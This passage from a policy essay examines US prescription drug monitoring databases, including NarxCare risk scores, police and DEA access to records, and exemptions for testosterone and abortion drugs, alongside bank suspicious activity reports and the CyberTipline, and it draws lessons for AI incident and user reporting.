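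There is also evidence against substitution. *State-level prescription drug monitoring program mandates and adolescent injection drug use* found that, in a survey of 17- and 18-year-olds in 47 states, mandates were associated with a 43 percent fall in the share who had ever injected drugs. This is compatible with more deaths among adults, since a mandate could keep some teenagers from starting on pills while pushing people who already depend on them toward the illegal market. In Victoria, Australia, mandatory checks began in 2020 together with limits on subsidies for opioids. *Prescription opioid supply-restricting policies and hospital use by people prescribed opioid medications* found fewer emergency visits for opioids there, a short-term rise in visits for other substances, and no change in hospital admissions.

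In 2024, 54,000 Americans died of opioid overdoses, and illegal opioids were the leading cause. Prescription databases do not record street fentanyl, so they would miss the opioids that cause the most deaths even if every doctor checked every patient.

### Risk scores

In more than 20 states, doctors who query the database see a patient's prescription record and scores that Bamboo Health's NarxCare software computes from it. The scores can appear in the patient's medical file or on a separate screen, next to a color-coded timeline of the prescriptions.

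Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) explains how the software calculates its scores. Each patient gets separate scores for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants. The software counts the patient's prescribers, pharmacies, doses and overlapping prescriptions over four periods, from the last 60 days to the last two years. It converts each count to a scale from 0 to 99, roughly the patient's percentile among everyone in the state's database. It then takes a weighted average in which doses count for half, and appends a digit for the number of active prescriptions. In the company's example, a patient with an average of 63 and two active narcotic prescriptions scores 632.

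The scores are easy to misread. A patient who takes only sedatives also gets a narcotic score, to alert doctors to the danger of combining sedatives with opioids, so a score above zero doesn't mean the patient has ever received an opioid. A cancer patient on a high dose from one doctor and someone collecting small prescriptions from many doctors could get similar scores.

The Overdose Risk Score runs from 000 to 999 and comes from a statistical model fitted to the records of over 5,000 people who died of unintentional overdoses in one Midwestern state and about 500,000 who didn't. It has nine inputs, although the company's website now gives ten. The total opioid dose over the last year has the most weight, at 25 to 30 percent, followed by the number of pharmacies the patient used over two years. The dose includes medications for opioid addiction such as buprenorphine, so starting treatment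 can raise a patient's score even though it lowers the risk of death.

Bamboo Health tested this model on data from a second state. The model flagged 63 percent of the people who had died, but also 59 percent of those who hadn't. The company reports a precision (the share of flagged patients who had died) of 52 percent, which fits its other figures only if it was calculated for equal numbers of people who died and people who didn't. The second state's data covered about 400 deaths and 32,000 other patients. At the reported error rates, the model would flag about 250 of the people who died and 19,000 of the others, so about one flagged patient in 75 would have died. The company notes that illegal opioids, which the database doesn't record, had become a much larger cause of death by then, and says that a newer version of the model performs better.

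Wang and colleagues rebuilt the model from the company's description, using California's database and a large set of insurance claims. Their versions had a precision of 1 to 32 percent, compared with the 75 percent the company reported for its original data. They suggest the company may use inputs or processing steps it hasn't disclosed. Much of the gap could also come from how rare the outcomes were, since only about 1 percent of the California patients received addiction medication, the outcome the researchers were trying to predict. The researchers acknowledge that the differences in data and outcomes limit the comparison.

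The narcotic score has done better in an independent test. *Validation and threshold identification of a prescription drug monitoring program clinical opioid risk metric* compared it with a World Health Organization questionnaire on substance use, given to people collecting opioids at 19 pharmacies. The lead researcher called the score "a useful initial screening tool" for opioid misuse. Bamboo Health then cited the study as confirmation that its product helps assess the risk of overdose death, which the questionnaire doesn't measure.

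The main criticism is that scores lead doctors to refuse care. Wang and colleagues describe mounting reports of patients denied pain treatment because of a score, particularly in marginalized communities. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens, and a doctor who refuses a patient with a high score might have refused after reading the prescriptions alone. The danger is still plausible, because doctors have little time, a three-digit number looks precise, and a regulator may be more likely to question a doctor for prescribing to a high-scoring patient than for turning one away.

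Bamboo Health replies that nobody should use a score as the sole reason for giving or refusing medication, that the software excludes race and insurance status, and that about 90 percent of patients have an overdose score below 400. It also says that the score "does not predict" whether a patient will die of an overdose. This seems to conflict with its 2023 overview, which describes the score as an indicator of the likelihood of such a death. Patients who think a doctor has wrongly refused them medication can complain to the state's database office or medical board. They can't open NarxCare themselves, but they can ask the state for their prescription data and request corrections.

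People also dispute which records the software uses. *Dosing Discrimination*, a law review article, says the company acknowledges drawing on court records and histories of sexual trauma. The company says NarxCare has never contained criminal, medical-claims or sexual assault data. But the *NarxCare Product Sheet* (2019) advertised predictive scores that could include medical claims, health records and criminal justice data. This doesn't prove that any state used those records, and the 2023 description lists only prescription data. The company could settle the question by publishing which inputs each state has used since the scores began.

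Doctors use NarxCare's scores, which no regulator has checked. Wang and colleagues note that the Food and Drug Administration's guidance treats software that gives a risk score for a disease as a medical device, yet NarxCare has not gone through the agency's review. In 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy, a patient-advocacy group, asked the agency to take the software off the market, but the agency rejected the petition on procedural grounds, according to Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’*.

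The scores come close to function creep in Koops's sense. Pharmacies send the same fields as before, but software now turns the state's dispensing records into a rating of each patient. A limit on use could have prevented this, for example by requiring independent validation before anyone uses the records to score a person. A limit on collection would not have, because the software needed no new data.

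### Reading a report and acting on it

Pharmacies' reports are close to complete, but the databases had no measurable effect on misuse in Medicare until states required doctors to check them. The AI laws also concentrate on the reporter's duties. New York's AI office, DIGIT, must review developers' incident reports but doesn't have to act on them. DIGIT will probably receive few enough reports to read them all, so reviewing them should be easier than checking a database is for a busy doctor. Deciding what to do is harder, and the act sets no deadline for that. The act could require DIGIT to decide within, say, 30 days whether to investigate an incident, and to record its reasons. If DIGIT only has to review reports, it could comply without changing anything, much as the Minnesota clinicians opened accounts and went on prescribing as before.

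## Police access to prescription databases

The leading US decision on central prescription files is the Supreme Court's *Whalen v. Roe* (1977). New York adopted a triplicate prescription system in 1972, under which the state health department received the name, address and age of every patient who filled a prescription for a Schedule II drug. About 100,000 forms reached Albany every month, and staff copied the details onto magnetic computer tape.

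Patients and doctors sued, arguing that the file invaded patients' privacy and would scare some of them away from treatment. They had a little evidence that it was affecting treatment. One child had stopped taking a prescribed medicine because of fears that the file would brand the child a drug addict. One adult had started getting his drugs in another state, and one doctor refused to prescribe Schedule II drugs. A lower court blocked the reporting of names because the state couldn't show that it needed them. In 20 months, officials had used the computer records in only two investigations of patients. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that a state may try a reasonable measure before proving it necessary, and that the legislature could end the file if it turned out to be "a mountain of useless information".

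The Court also relied on New York's safeguards. The state kept the forms in a vault for five years and then destroyed them, and no terminal outside the computer room could read the tapes. Seventeen health department employees had access to the files, and 24 investigators could follow up signs of overprescribing. Anyone who willfully disclosed a patient's identity faced up to a year in prison. Police investigating a crime could get a record only with a court order or judicial subpoena.

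The justices expressly declined to rule on unwarranted disclosure of the stored data or on systems without comparable safeguards. The patients had cited Fourth Amendment precedents on narrowly focused intrusions during criminal investigations, and the Court declined in a footnote to extend them to a general reporting duty. But a detective's search of a suspect's prescriptions is much closer to the intrusions in those cases. Justice Brennan, who joined the opinion, added that easily accessible computer records "vastly increase the potential for abuse" and might one day need some curb.

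Today's databases have few of the features that reassured the Court in *Whalen*. Doctors' software queries Louisiana's database millions of times a month, most states can exchange records, and in 2016 Virginia still held prescription records from 2003. *Whalen* is therefore good authority for collecting the records, but it gives only weak support for letting police read them without a judge's approval.

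### What police must show

State rules on police access range from a complete ban to a password:

- Missouri's 2021 law bars police and licensing bodies from the data, according to Phelps Dunbar's *Will Missouri’s New PDMP Limit How Law Enforcement Can Use Prescriber Data?* (2021).
- Minnesota requires a search warrant signed by a judge in the state. Staff process requests within three business days, according to the Minnesota Prescription Monitoring Program's *Resources for Law Enforcement PMP Requestors*.
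- Oregon requires a court order or warrant based on probable cause, and the Oregon PDMP does not accept a subpoena.
- Pennsylvania requires a court order for some classes of drugs, but the police need to show only an active investigation likely to lead to an arrest or prosecution and reasonable suspicion of a crime. The rule is in the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *35 Pa. Stat. § 872.9*.
- Wisconsin accepts a request from an agency with an "active and specific" investigation to which the records are reasonably related, according to the Wisconsin ePDMP.
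- Indiana gave officers their own accounts and asked only for a case number, and West Virginia didn't ask even for that, officials told Greenblatt and Hill for *Your prescriptions aren’t private*, a 2016 Scripps News investigation.

Pennsylvania also has a use limit, which is rare. Police may use the data only to establish probable cause for a search or arrest warrant. An officer who finds something suspicious must then presumably get trial evidence from the pharmacy or the doctor, with a judge's approval.

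A study published in *JAMA* in October 2024 has the most recent full count of state rules on police access to prescription databases. Eleven states required police to get a warrant, 14 required a subpoena, and 24 required neither. Missouri was the only state that gave police no access, according to the Health in Justice Action Lab, which describes the study's methods. In 14 states, the database program could send reports to police without a request, and 42 states allowed data-sharing agreements with other states.

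The *JAMA* count covers laws as of January 2023, and its categories are rough. A subpoena may come from a grand jury, a court or the agency itself, and these offer very different protection. Sources also disagree about individual states. Greenblatt and Hill described California as having a warrant requirement, but a California State Senate press release about the *JAMA* study listed it among the states requiring neither a warrant nor a subpoena. The Marshall Project's *Guess Who's Tracking Your Prescription Drugs?*, from 2017, reported 27 states where investigators needed a warrant or the permission of a court or grand jury. That is close to the 25 states in the later study that required a warrant or subpoena, so the number with such protections may have changed little.

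States have both added and dropped warrant requirements. Rhode Island required police to get a warrant when it set up its current database in 2014. The attorney general's office then argued that the requirement significantly hampered investigations of overprescribing doctors and "pill mills", clinics that sell opioid prescriptions with little or no medical examination. The legislature dropped the requirement in 2017 over the objections of the American Civil Liberties Union and more than twenty medical associations (Lapatin 2018, *Rhode Island's Prescription Drug Database*).

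Rhode Island's law-enforcement exception opens its prescription database only to trained drug-diversion investigators from four federal agencies and the attorney general's Medicaid fraud unit. Each investigator must certify in writing that the request furthers an active investigation, and the agency must file quarterly reports on the data it receives. These rules do limit access, but they depend on the investigators' own word, because no outsider checks a request before the state releases the record.

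Arizona's pharmacy board, by contrast, may now give records to police only if they have a valid search warrant and an open investigation or complaint. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2434* (2026) updated the board's recordkeeping rule to match, requiring it to keep search warrants, rather than affidavits, for two years. The change suggests that officers once had only to swear that they had an investigation.

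### How often police look

Greenblatt and Hill asked the state programs how many times police had searched their databases in 2014 and 2015. In states that required no warrant or other court authorization, police searched at least 344,921 prescription histories, more than six times the number of police searches in states with stronger safeguards. Thirty-one states let police search the databases without a warrant, and 15 of those confirmed that officers could log in directly.

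The total is probably too low, since Alabama, Georgia, Maine and New Jersey declined to give figures. It also doesn't measure how many people police looked up, because one suspect's history could be counted several times. The sixfold ratio is harder to interpret because more states lacked safeguards than had them. Comparing two large states is more useful. Police in Texas, which required no warrant, made 57,477 requests, more than three times as many as in California. California had nearly 50 percent more people, so the rate per resident was over four times higher in Texas.

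A high number of searches doesn't prove misuse, and a low number could mean a strict rule blocked good investigations. Audits could help explain these numbers, but 34 of the 49 programs that answered the survey had never conducted one. Of the 31 states with warrantless access, 23 had never done so, including New Mexico. The Albuquerque police told the reporters they had never requested access to the database, yet state records showed that one of the department's officers had made 35 requests in 2015. The official in charge of the state's program couldn't explain the discrepancy.

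### The fire department search in Utah

In 2013, officials found that someone had tampered with vials of morphine and other strong drugs in ambulances around Salt Lake City. A police officer in the suburb of Cottonwood Heights, who had no suspects, logged into Utah's prescription database, which required no warrant, and searched the records of all 480 fire department employees.

The search didn't identify the thief, and nobody was ever charged with the tampering. But the officer noticed that Marlon Jones, an assistant fire chief, and Ryan Pyle, a paramedic, had each received several opioid prescriptions. Prosecutors charged both men with felonies for obtaining drugs under false pretenses. The prescriptions were legitimate, but prosecutors took more than a year to drop the charges. The department had suspended Jones a few months after promoting him. Pyle and his wife were adopting two boys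 when he was charged, and they feared losing them.

The mayor of Cottonwood Heights said that the police had acted "purely according to the way the state law permitted". He conceded that they could have made a narrower search but saw no problem with warrantless searches if the law allowed them. He seems to have been right about the law, which put almost no limit on what an officer with an account could look up or do with the results. The search began with a real crime, so even a rule requiring an open investigation might not have stopped it. A judge would very likely have refused to approve a search of 480 people's medical histories when there was no reason to suspect any one of them.

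A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of Jones's and Pyle's lawsuits without deciding whether the search was constitutional. Khoury's *Prescription Records Available Without Warrant* explains that the individual defendants had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. The claims against the city failed because of faults in how the plaintiffs had pleaded and filed them. Few courts had ruled on these databases, so it was hard to show that a right was clearly established. This shows a weakness of relying on lawsuits to limit the use of a new registry, since the first people harmed are the least likely to win.

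Utah's legislature required police to get a search warrant to use the state's prescription database, starting in May 2015. A state audit that December sampled earlier searches by four police agencies and concluded that more than half of the cases may have involved questionable use. In 1995, when the program was new, Utah's governor had written to legislative leaders that he would seek to disband the database if anyone used it for anything but its intended purpose. In 2015 the state kept the database and changed the access rule instead.

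### Federal subpoenas against state warrant rules

Utah's new rule soon came into conflict with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal agency that enforces drug laws. The federal Controlled Substances Act lets the DEA use an administrative subpoena to demand any records it finds "relevant or material" to a drug investigation. The DEA used this power against warrant rules in three states and won each time.

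The DEA served two subpoenas on Oregon's prescription database program, one for a patient's records and one for everything two doctors had prescribed. Oregon asked a federal court to declare that the agency needed a court order to get such records. The ACLU joined the case on behalf of a doctor and four patients, including two transgender men who took testosterone and feared that investigators would mistake them for steroid abusers, as Filter's *DEA Wants to Surveil Patients. Trans Men Stopped Them Once Before* recounts.

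In 2014 the district judge ruled that the DEA's subpoenas violated the Fourth Amendment. The DEA had invoked the third-party doctrine, but the judge reasoned that patients don't voluntarily give their information to the database, because the law requires it to be reported. Patients could avoid this only by going without treatment or leaving the state, according to Pharmacy Times' *Does the DEA Need a Warrant to Get PDMP Database Information?* (2015).

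The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that ruling in 2017 without deciding the privacy question. It held that the Controlled Substances Act overrode Oregon's statute because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over conflicting state law. Chamberlain summarizes that part of the decision in *An Oregon State Statute Requiring a Court Order Before Disclosing Prescription Monitoring*. The patients and the doctor wanted a ruling on the Fourth Amendment, but the court held that they lacked standing, the concrete personal injury needed to ask for one. Oregon could sue, but it had only its own statute to rely on.

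A month later, a district judge in Utah enforced a subpoena for about a year of one provider's controlled-drug prescriptions. This judge did decide the constitutional question, holding that doctors and patients have no reasonable expectation of privacy "in the highly regulated prescription drug industry", according to The Marshall Project. The year before, when the DEA was already suing Utah, a spokesperson for the agency had written in an email to Scripps that "it's up to each state" how to manage access by police, including the DEA.

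In July 2018, New Hampshire's attorney general refused to comply with a DEA subpoena for one person's prescription records. He argued that the Controlled Substances Act didn't let federal agents compel a state to hand over records, and that they should show probable cause in state court like local police, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2018). The DEA won in the trial court. On appeal, the ACLU of Massachusetts (2019) argued that the reasoning in *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court's 2018 ruling on phone location records, also protected prescription records. The First Circuit, the appeals court for most of New England, disagreed in 2022 and enforced the subpoena.

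Under these cases, state warrant rules bind only state and local police. A federal agent can get the same record from Oregon or Minnesota with a subpoena that the agency issues itself. Phelps Dunbar, a law firm that advises doctors, says nearly all of these subpoenas ask the recipient to keep them secret, so the doctor or patient can't object before the state hands over the data. New York's limits on who may see AI developers' reports would likewise not stop a federal agency with similar subpoena power from getting the reports.

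### Doctors, patients and a closely regulated trade

State agencies have also won access without a warrant. In *Lewis v. Superior Court*, decided in July 2017, the California Supreme Court considered the state medical board's investigation of a doctor, Alwin Lewis. The complaint concerned a diet he had recommended, but the board's investigators pulled his prescribing history from the state database, including the records of hundreds of patients. The court held that this did not violate the patients' right to privacy under the state constitution, because the state's interest in preventing drug abuse and protecting patients from bad doctors justified any intrusion.

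That search at least had a purpose close to the database's, since a medical board licenses doctors and can discipline them for overprescribing. But the patients had done nothing to attract attention, and no one had to tell them that an investigator had read their records.

*United States v. Motley* went further because the police were investigating a patient. Nevada officers looked up Myron Motley's opioid prescriptions in the state database without a warrant, and prosecutors charged him with conspiring to distribute controlled drugs. A Ninth Circuit panel upheld his conviction, reasoning that the government regulates opioids so pervasively that patients can't reasonably expect privacy in their opioid prescription records.

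The panel limited its holding to opioids. The ACLU's *United States v. Motley* points out that the reasoning would apply equally to other controlled drugs, including common treatments for serious illnesses. The ACLU also objects to basing the argument on the rule for closely regulated industries, such as liquor and firearms. Courts allow warrantless inspections in those industries because surprise visits are the only effective way to check that a business follows the rules. People who open a gun shop know that inspectors will come, but a patient with a broken leg hasn't entered the drug trade. The police in *Motley* were also looking for evidence of a crime.

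The ACLU's argument is stronger where patients are concerned. The exception makes sense for a pharmacist, who holds a license and must keep records for inspection. If it also covered customers, stricter regulation of a product would leave its buyers with less privacy. But courts disagree about patients' records. *Fourth Amendment Protections of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2021) contrasts a 2006 decision in Kentucky, which allowed police to obtain a database report without a warrant, with a 2009 decision in Louisiana, which required a warrant for a patient's pharmacy records.

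### Is a warrant too much to ask?

The strongest practical argument for easier access is that investigators often can't get a warrant until they've seen the data. A pill mill may look like any other clinic from the outside, and the prescribing pattern that distinguishes it, such as hundreds of patients on the same high dose, is visible only in the database. According to Phelps Dunbar, the databases provide the basis for a huge number of federal investigations of doctors, nurses and pharmacists.

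This argument is good for access to data about prescribers but much weaker for data about patients. An investigator who wants to find pill mills needs totals for each doctor, which a program could supply without patients' names. Suspicious totals would help establish probable cause for a warrant to see the rest. The program's own staff can also look for patterns without letting police browse the records. Arizona's board must review the data and notify the relevant licensing board if it has reason to believe that someone acted illegally or unprofessionally.

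Officials also say that agents don't browse the databases. The director of the national center that assists these programs told The Marshall Project that police don't "just go in to look at people's health records". Pain News Network's *Are Rx Drug Databases ‘Trojan Horses’ for Law Enforcement?* reported that a DEA investigator told medical providers "we don't go fishing" in the data. That may be true of most agents, but the Utah search was a fishing expedition in the ordinary sense, and programs that have never audited their users can't know how common such searches are.

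Jennifer Oliva, a law professor and the leading critic of warrantless access, argues in *Prescription-Drug Policing* (2020) that the DEA already needed a warrant under the Supreme Court's older precedents and that *Carpenter* strengthened that argument. Prescription records can reveal a diagnosis, such as anxiety, addiction or gender dysphoria. Like location records, they accumulate automatically over years. Patients share them even less voluntarily than phone users share their location, since state law requires pharmacists to report them.

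Courts had not accepted this reasoning by early 2024, and both the First Circuit and the *Motley* panel ruled the other way after *Carpenter*. But those rulings predate *Chatrie*, in which the Supreme Court declined in June 2026 to apply the third-party doctrine to Google's location records. *Chatrie* seriously weakens the claim that patients give up their privacy by filling a prescription. It has less effect on the closely regulated industry argument, which doesn't depend on whether patients shared the information voluntarily, so an appeals court could follow *Chatrie* and still side with the police on that ground. The next court to consider the question will probably have to decide whether patients are part of the industry.

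Oliva also calls the databases law enforcement tools "dressed up in public-health-promoting rhetoric". This fairly describes the early programs, which police agencies developed for their own investigations, but it weakens the charge of function creep. If the databases were always meant for the police, police access was their original purpose, and the better complaint is that states told doctors and patients otherwise.

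Critics have only thin evidence that police access scares people away from treatment. An Oregon doctor said in an affidavit that many colleagues had become unwilling to prescribe necessary painkillers for fear of the police. In a small study of Reddit posts, the law professor Leo Beletsky found signs that patients became less likely to seek help after a doctor turned them away because of database records. The national center's director says there is no evidence of a chilling effect. Neither side seems to have compared treatment in states that changed their access rules, although the changes in Rhode Island and Utah would be an obvious test.

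### Testosterone and abortion drugs

The newest dispute is over drugs that some states now restrict for reasons unrelated to addiction. Testosterone is a federally controlled drug because athletes misuse it, so the databases have long included it. Doctors also prescribe it to transgender men and to other men with low hormone levels. Estrogen isn't federally controlled, and most databases don't cover it. The *JAMA* study found that, of the 18 states that banned gender-affirming care for minors, ten required neither a warrant nor a subpoena for police to see testosterone records, five required a subpoena, and three required a warrant.

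In late 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton sued three doctors under the state's ban on gender-transition treatment for minors. The first suit accused a Dallas pediatrician of prescribing testosterone to at least 21 patients aged 14 to 17. In *Ken Paxton Can Access Your Prescription Records*, Caraballo infers that investigators found the doctors through the state's prescription database, because the complaints gave detailed counts and nearly all the patients were taking testosterone. When the state pharmacy board received a public-records request, it withheld documents related to testosterone prescriptions for minors, which the attorney general's office described as part of the board's investigative files.

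This shows that the pharmacy board was investigating, but not that the attorney general used the database, and Caraballo acknowledges there is no "smoking gun". The office could have relied on tips, insurance records or the doctors' own files. But Texas requires no warrant, so its access rules would not have prevented the office from searching the database.

If the inference is right, the case is an unusually clear example of secondary use. The database already included testosterone and investigators already had access, so the records became evidence of a new offense as soon as the legislature created one, without anyone adding a drug, a field or a user. Someone reading the text of the database law in 2020 could not have predicted this from it.

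States can also add drugs to their databases. Louisiana has classified mifepristone, which doctors use for abortions and to treat miscarriages, as a controlled substance, so its database could now track prescriptions for it. In many states the pharmacy board can add a "drug of concern" without a legislative vote. An article in *City Journal*, a conservative magazine, proposed that states add estrogen and puberty blockers. Caraballo reports that nine states' databases include a diagnosis code, which may show police why a patient takes a drug. In *Expecting Medication Surveillance*, Oliva (2024) warns that sharing data between states could expose patients who travel for care that is legal where they receive it, and urges governments to keep these prescriptions out of the databases.

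Several states have begun to keep some prescriptions out of their databases and to remove or block access to older records. Colorado exempted testosterone from reporting in May 2025 and blocked access to the archived records. California's *AB 82* stops pharmacies from reporting testosterone or mifepristone to the state database and requires officials to remove certain older records by January 1, 2027. Illinois went furthest with *Public Act 104-0535*, which the governor signed in June 2026. It excludes testosterone, estrogen, puberty blockers and two abortion drugs from reporting, and orders officials to purge all existing testosterone records by January 1, 2027. In Rhode Island, which dropped its warrant rule, a 2026 Senate bill would purge testosterone records from July 2027.

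California's Department of Justice may share prescription database records with police from other states only if they present a valid warrant, subpoena or court order. State and local agencies may not help an out-of-state case that would punish someone for care that California protects. Unauthorized access or disclosure is a misdemeanor, according to LCW's *SB 497 Medical Information About Legally Protected Healthcare Activity*.

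One objection to the exemptions is that they protect only some patients. Complete Colorado (2025), a conservative news site, complained that the new law hid testosterone prescriptions even from doctors while leaving everyone else's prescriptions open to scrutiny. The objection is fair, because a patient who takes medication for anxiety or opioid addiction has just as much to fear from a curious officer. A general warrant requirement would protect both groups. Doctors lose some information, but the loss is probably small, since the database is meant to prevent opioid deaths and addiction, and testosterone contributes little to either.

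Still, deletion has one large advantage over a warrant rule. The DEA's subpoenas override state limits on access, but they can't produce a record the state has deleted, and the Controlled Substances Act doesn't require states to keep these databases. Deletion by the state doesn't remove the pharmacies' own prescription records, though, which they have to keep. The eight largest US pharmacy chains told members of Congress in 2023 that they give customers' records to police in response to subpoenas, according to Popular Science's *Law enforcements can obtain prescription records from pharmacy giants without a warrant*. In 2020 the DEA sought to buy software that would give its agents "unlimited access" to more than 85 percent of controlled-drug prescriptions nationwide. The records would not name patients, but the contractor would have to supply the names within three business days of a subpoena.

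## Reports about customers and users

Pharmacists report every controlled drug they dispense, so an entry in a prescription database doesn't imply suspicion. Banks, online platforms and AI companies report only the customers they suspect of committing or planning a crime, and those customers usually don't know they have been reported.

For decades, US law has required banks to report suspicious customers. It also requires online platforms to report the child sexual abuse material they discover. But AI companies mostly decide for themselves when to call the police. Governments began to question this after a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, when they learned that OpenAI had banned the killer's account months earlier without telling anyone.

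### What banks must report

Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a US bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. It must do so when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that money comes from a crime, that a customer is evading the reporting rules, or that a transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. The threshold is $5,000 if the bank can identify a suspect and $25,000 if it can't, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). For suspected money laundering, the threshold is $5,000 whether or not the bank can identify a suspect.

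Typically, software flags an unusual pattern, and an analyst reviews the account and writes a short narrative if nothing explains the pattern. The bank normally has 30 days to file. It doesn't need proof, or even the probable cause a detective needs for a warrant.

The law forbids a bank to disclose a suspicious activity report (SAR), or anything that would reveal one, even to the customer it concerns. The National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Clarify What Banks May Tell Customers and Other Third Parties* explains that disclosure could tip off suspects, damage investigations, endanger the people who file reports and discourage banks from reporting. A willful disclosure can bring up to five years in prison. The customer therefore has no chance to explain, for example, that unusual deposits came from selling a car.

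The customer also can't sue over the report, because federal law protects banks from liability for filing. At least two federal appeals courts have held that a bank doesn't have to show good faith to be protected. Banks can be fined for failing to file. In October 2024 FinCEN fined TD Bank $1.3 billion, partly for not reporting suspicious transactions.

FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with bank regulators on September 2, clarified what banks may tell customers without changing the existing rules. Banks may discuss the underlying transactions with a customer, even if a reasonable person could deduce from the conversation that a SAR exists. They may also say that they closed an account because of suspected fraud, but they may not say whether they filed a SAR. The statement was partly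 a response to a presidential order on fair access to banking, which had raised concerns about transparency toward customers.

### Who searches the reports

Financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000, which do not require suspicion.

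According to the same review, 464 federal, state and local agencies have access to FinCEN's search tool, and their staff ran 2.52 million searches in the year. Certain federal agencies that have connected the data to their own systems ran another 61.38 million, so many that most must have been automated. Users need authorization and an official purpose, but not a warrant, because *Miller* still applies to bank records.

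The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is one of the heaviest users of SARs. Its criminal investigators searched them 2.2 million times in the year, according to the IRS (2026). In 94 federal court districts, they also lead or take part in teams that meet regularly to read the reports and assign leads to whichever federal agency seems right.

Very little government use of Bank Secrecy Act reports counts as secondary use, because the Act's purposes include criminal, tax and regulatory investigations as well as intelligence work against terrorism. An agent who opens a money-laundering report to find unpaid taxes is using it as intended.

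New kinds of information may also enter the reports. On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed rules stating explicitly that banks can ask about the immigration and employment status of the owners of their corporate customers. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't generally require banks to ask. The proposal also leaves the SAR rules unchanged. But a bank that learns a business owner lacks legal status may have to decide whether that makes a transaction suspicious, and all 464 agencies can search anything it writes in a SAR.

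### Too many reports?

IRS investigators searched Bank Secrecy Act reports in 94 percent of their cases in fiscal 2025, and 88.6 percent of the cases they opened had at least one report connected to the main suspect. But only 11.7 percent of their investigations began with a report, which in about nine in ten of those cases was a suspicious activity report (SAR). The reports seem much more useful for filling in the background of people already under investigation than for finding new suspects.

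The FBI's figures suggest the same. FinCEN's review lists five FBI programs, covering financial crime, terrorism, drugs, corruption and organized crime. Subjects of their investigations appeared in about 20,000 SARs during the year, less than half a percent of the 4.8 million filed. That share understates the value of the reports, because other agencies have cases too and a SAR can become useful years later.

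In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed 19 banks about their suspicious activity reports (SARs). Law enforcement followed up with the median bank on 4 percent of them. The banks had an interest in a low figure, and an agent can use a SAR without contacting the bank.

FinCEN's own survey had more favorable results, with 91 percent of respondents who search the data finding it valuable for detecting and deterring crime. About 1,400 users responded, in a year when FinCEN trained 15,300. The bureau warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness, and people who find the database useless are presumably less likely to respond.

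The usual explanation for the volume of reports is defensive filing. A bank risks a large fine if it fails to file a required report but no penalty if it files an unnecessary one, so filing is the safe choice when an analyst is in doubt. Regulators have started to discourage this. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking agencies told banks that they don't have to file merely because a customer's cash deposits come close to $10,000, and don't have to record why they decided not to file.

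In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a larger reform, which it said would let firms concentrate on higher-risk activity (FinCEN, 2026). Treasury officials complained that the existing system too often measures success by the volume of policies, procedures and reports, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026). Yet the proposal would not change the SAR requirement, as the consultancy K2 Integrity points out. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was also considering higher reporting thresholds and might take account of how long a bank has known a customer.

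Anthony, of the libertarian Cato Institute, wants the Treasury to raise the thresholds for every report at least in line with inflation. The $5,000 trigger, set in 1996, would be roughly $10,000 today. The best evidence against doing this comes from cash reports, where larger reports aren't necessarily more useful. The IRS puts the median cash report that its investigators used at between $12,000 and $12,543, so a threshold of $20,000 would have removed more than half of the reports they found useful.

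### The CyberTipline

Online platforms report child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, which is run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that gets much of its money from the federal government. A provider that gains actual knowledge of such material on its service must report it as soon as reasonably possible. A 2024 law, the REPORT Act, extended the duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement and raised the maximum fine for a large provider's first failure to $850,000. Providers have broad protection from lawsuits over what they report.

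The law does not require companies to search their users' files. Many large platforms scan voluntarily, usually by comparing files with digital fingerprints of known images. Congress had a constitutional reason not to require scanning. If the government compelled a company to scan, courts could treat the company as the government's agent and each scan as a warrantless search, which would put the evidence in every resulting case at risk of exclusion.

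The Fourth Amendment applies to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children even though it is a private charity. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter had matched one of four images attached to an email from Walter Ackerman. AOL forwarded the whole email to the center, where an analyst opened it and viewed all four images without a warrant. The federal appeals court in Denver held that the center is a governmental entity because Congress has given it law-enforcement duties and powers that no private person has. The opinion, by then-Judge Neil Gorsuch, added that even if the center were private, it would have been acting as the government's agent. The analyst had carried out a search by opening attachments that AOL's filter had not matched, which went further than AOL had. The courts still upheld Ackerman's conviction because they found that the center had acted in good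 faith.

A clearinghouse for AI companies' reports about users would probably have the same legal status if a statute set it up the same way. The ruling also gives some weight to whether an employee has looked at the material. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the appeals court for the western states held that police needed a warrant to open files that Google's software had matched but no Google employee had viewed, though other appeals courts have ruled differently.

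In 2024 the CyberTipline received 20.5 million reports, down from 36.2 million in 2023. Part of the drop came from a change that let platforms combine related reports. The 2024 reports covered 29.2 million incidents.

AI companies now contribute a growing share of reports. OpenAI sent about 75,000 in the first half of 2025, compared with fewer than 1,000 in the first half of 2024. The center received more than a million reports connected to generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. Most came from Amazon, which had found the material in data it gathered for training models. The center said it could do little with these reports because Amazon didn't say where the files came from. Because so many reports lead to no child or offender, the total is also a poor measure of how much abuse there is.

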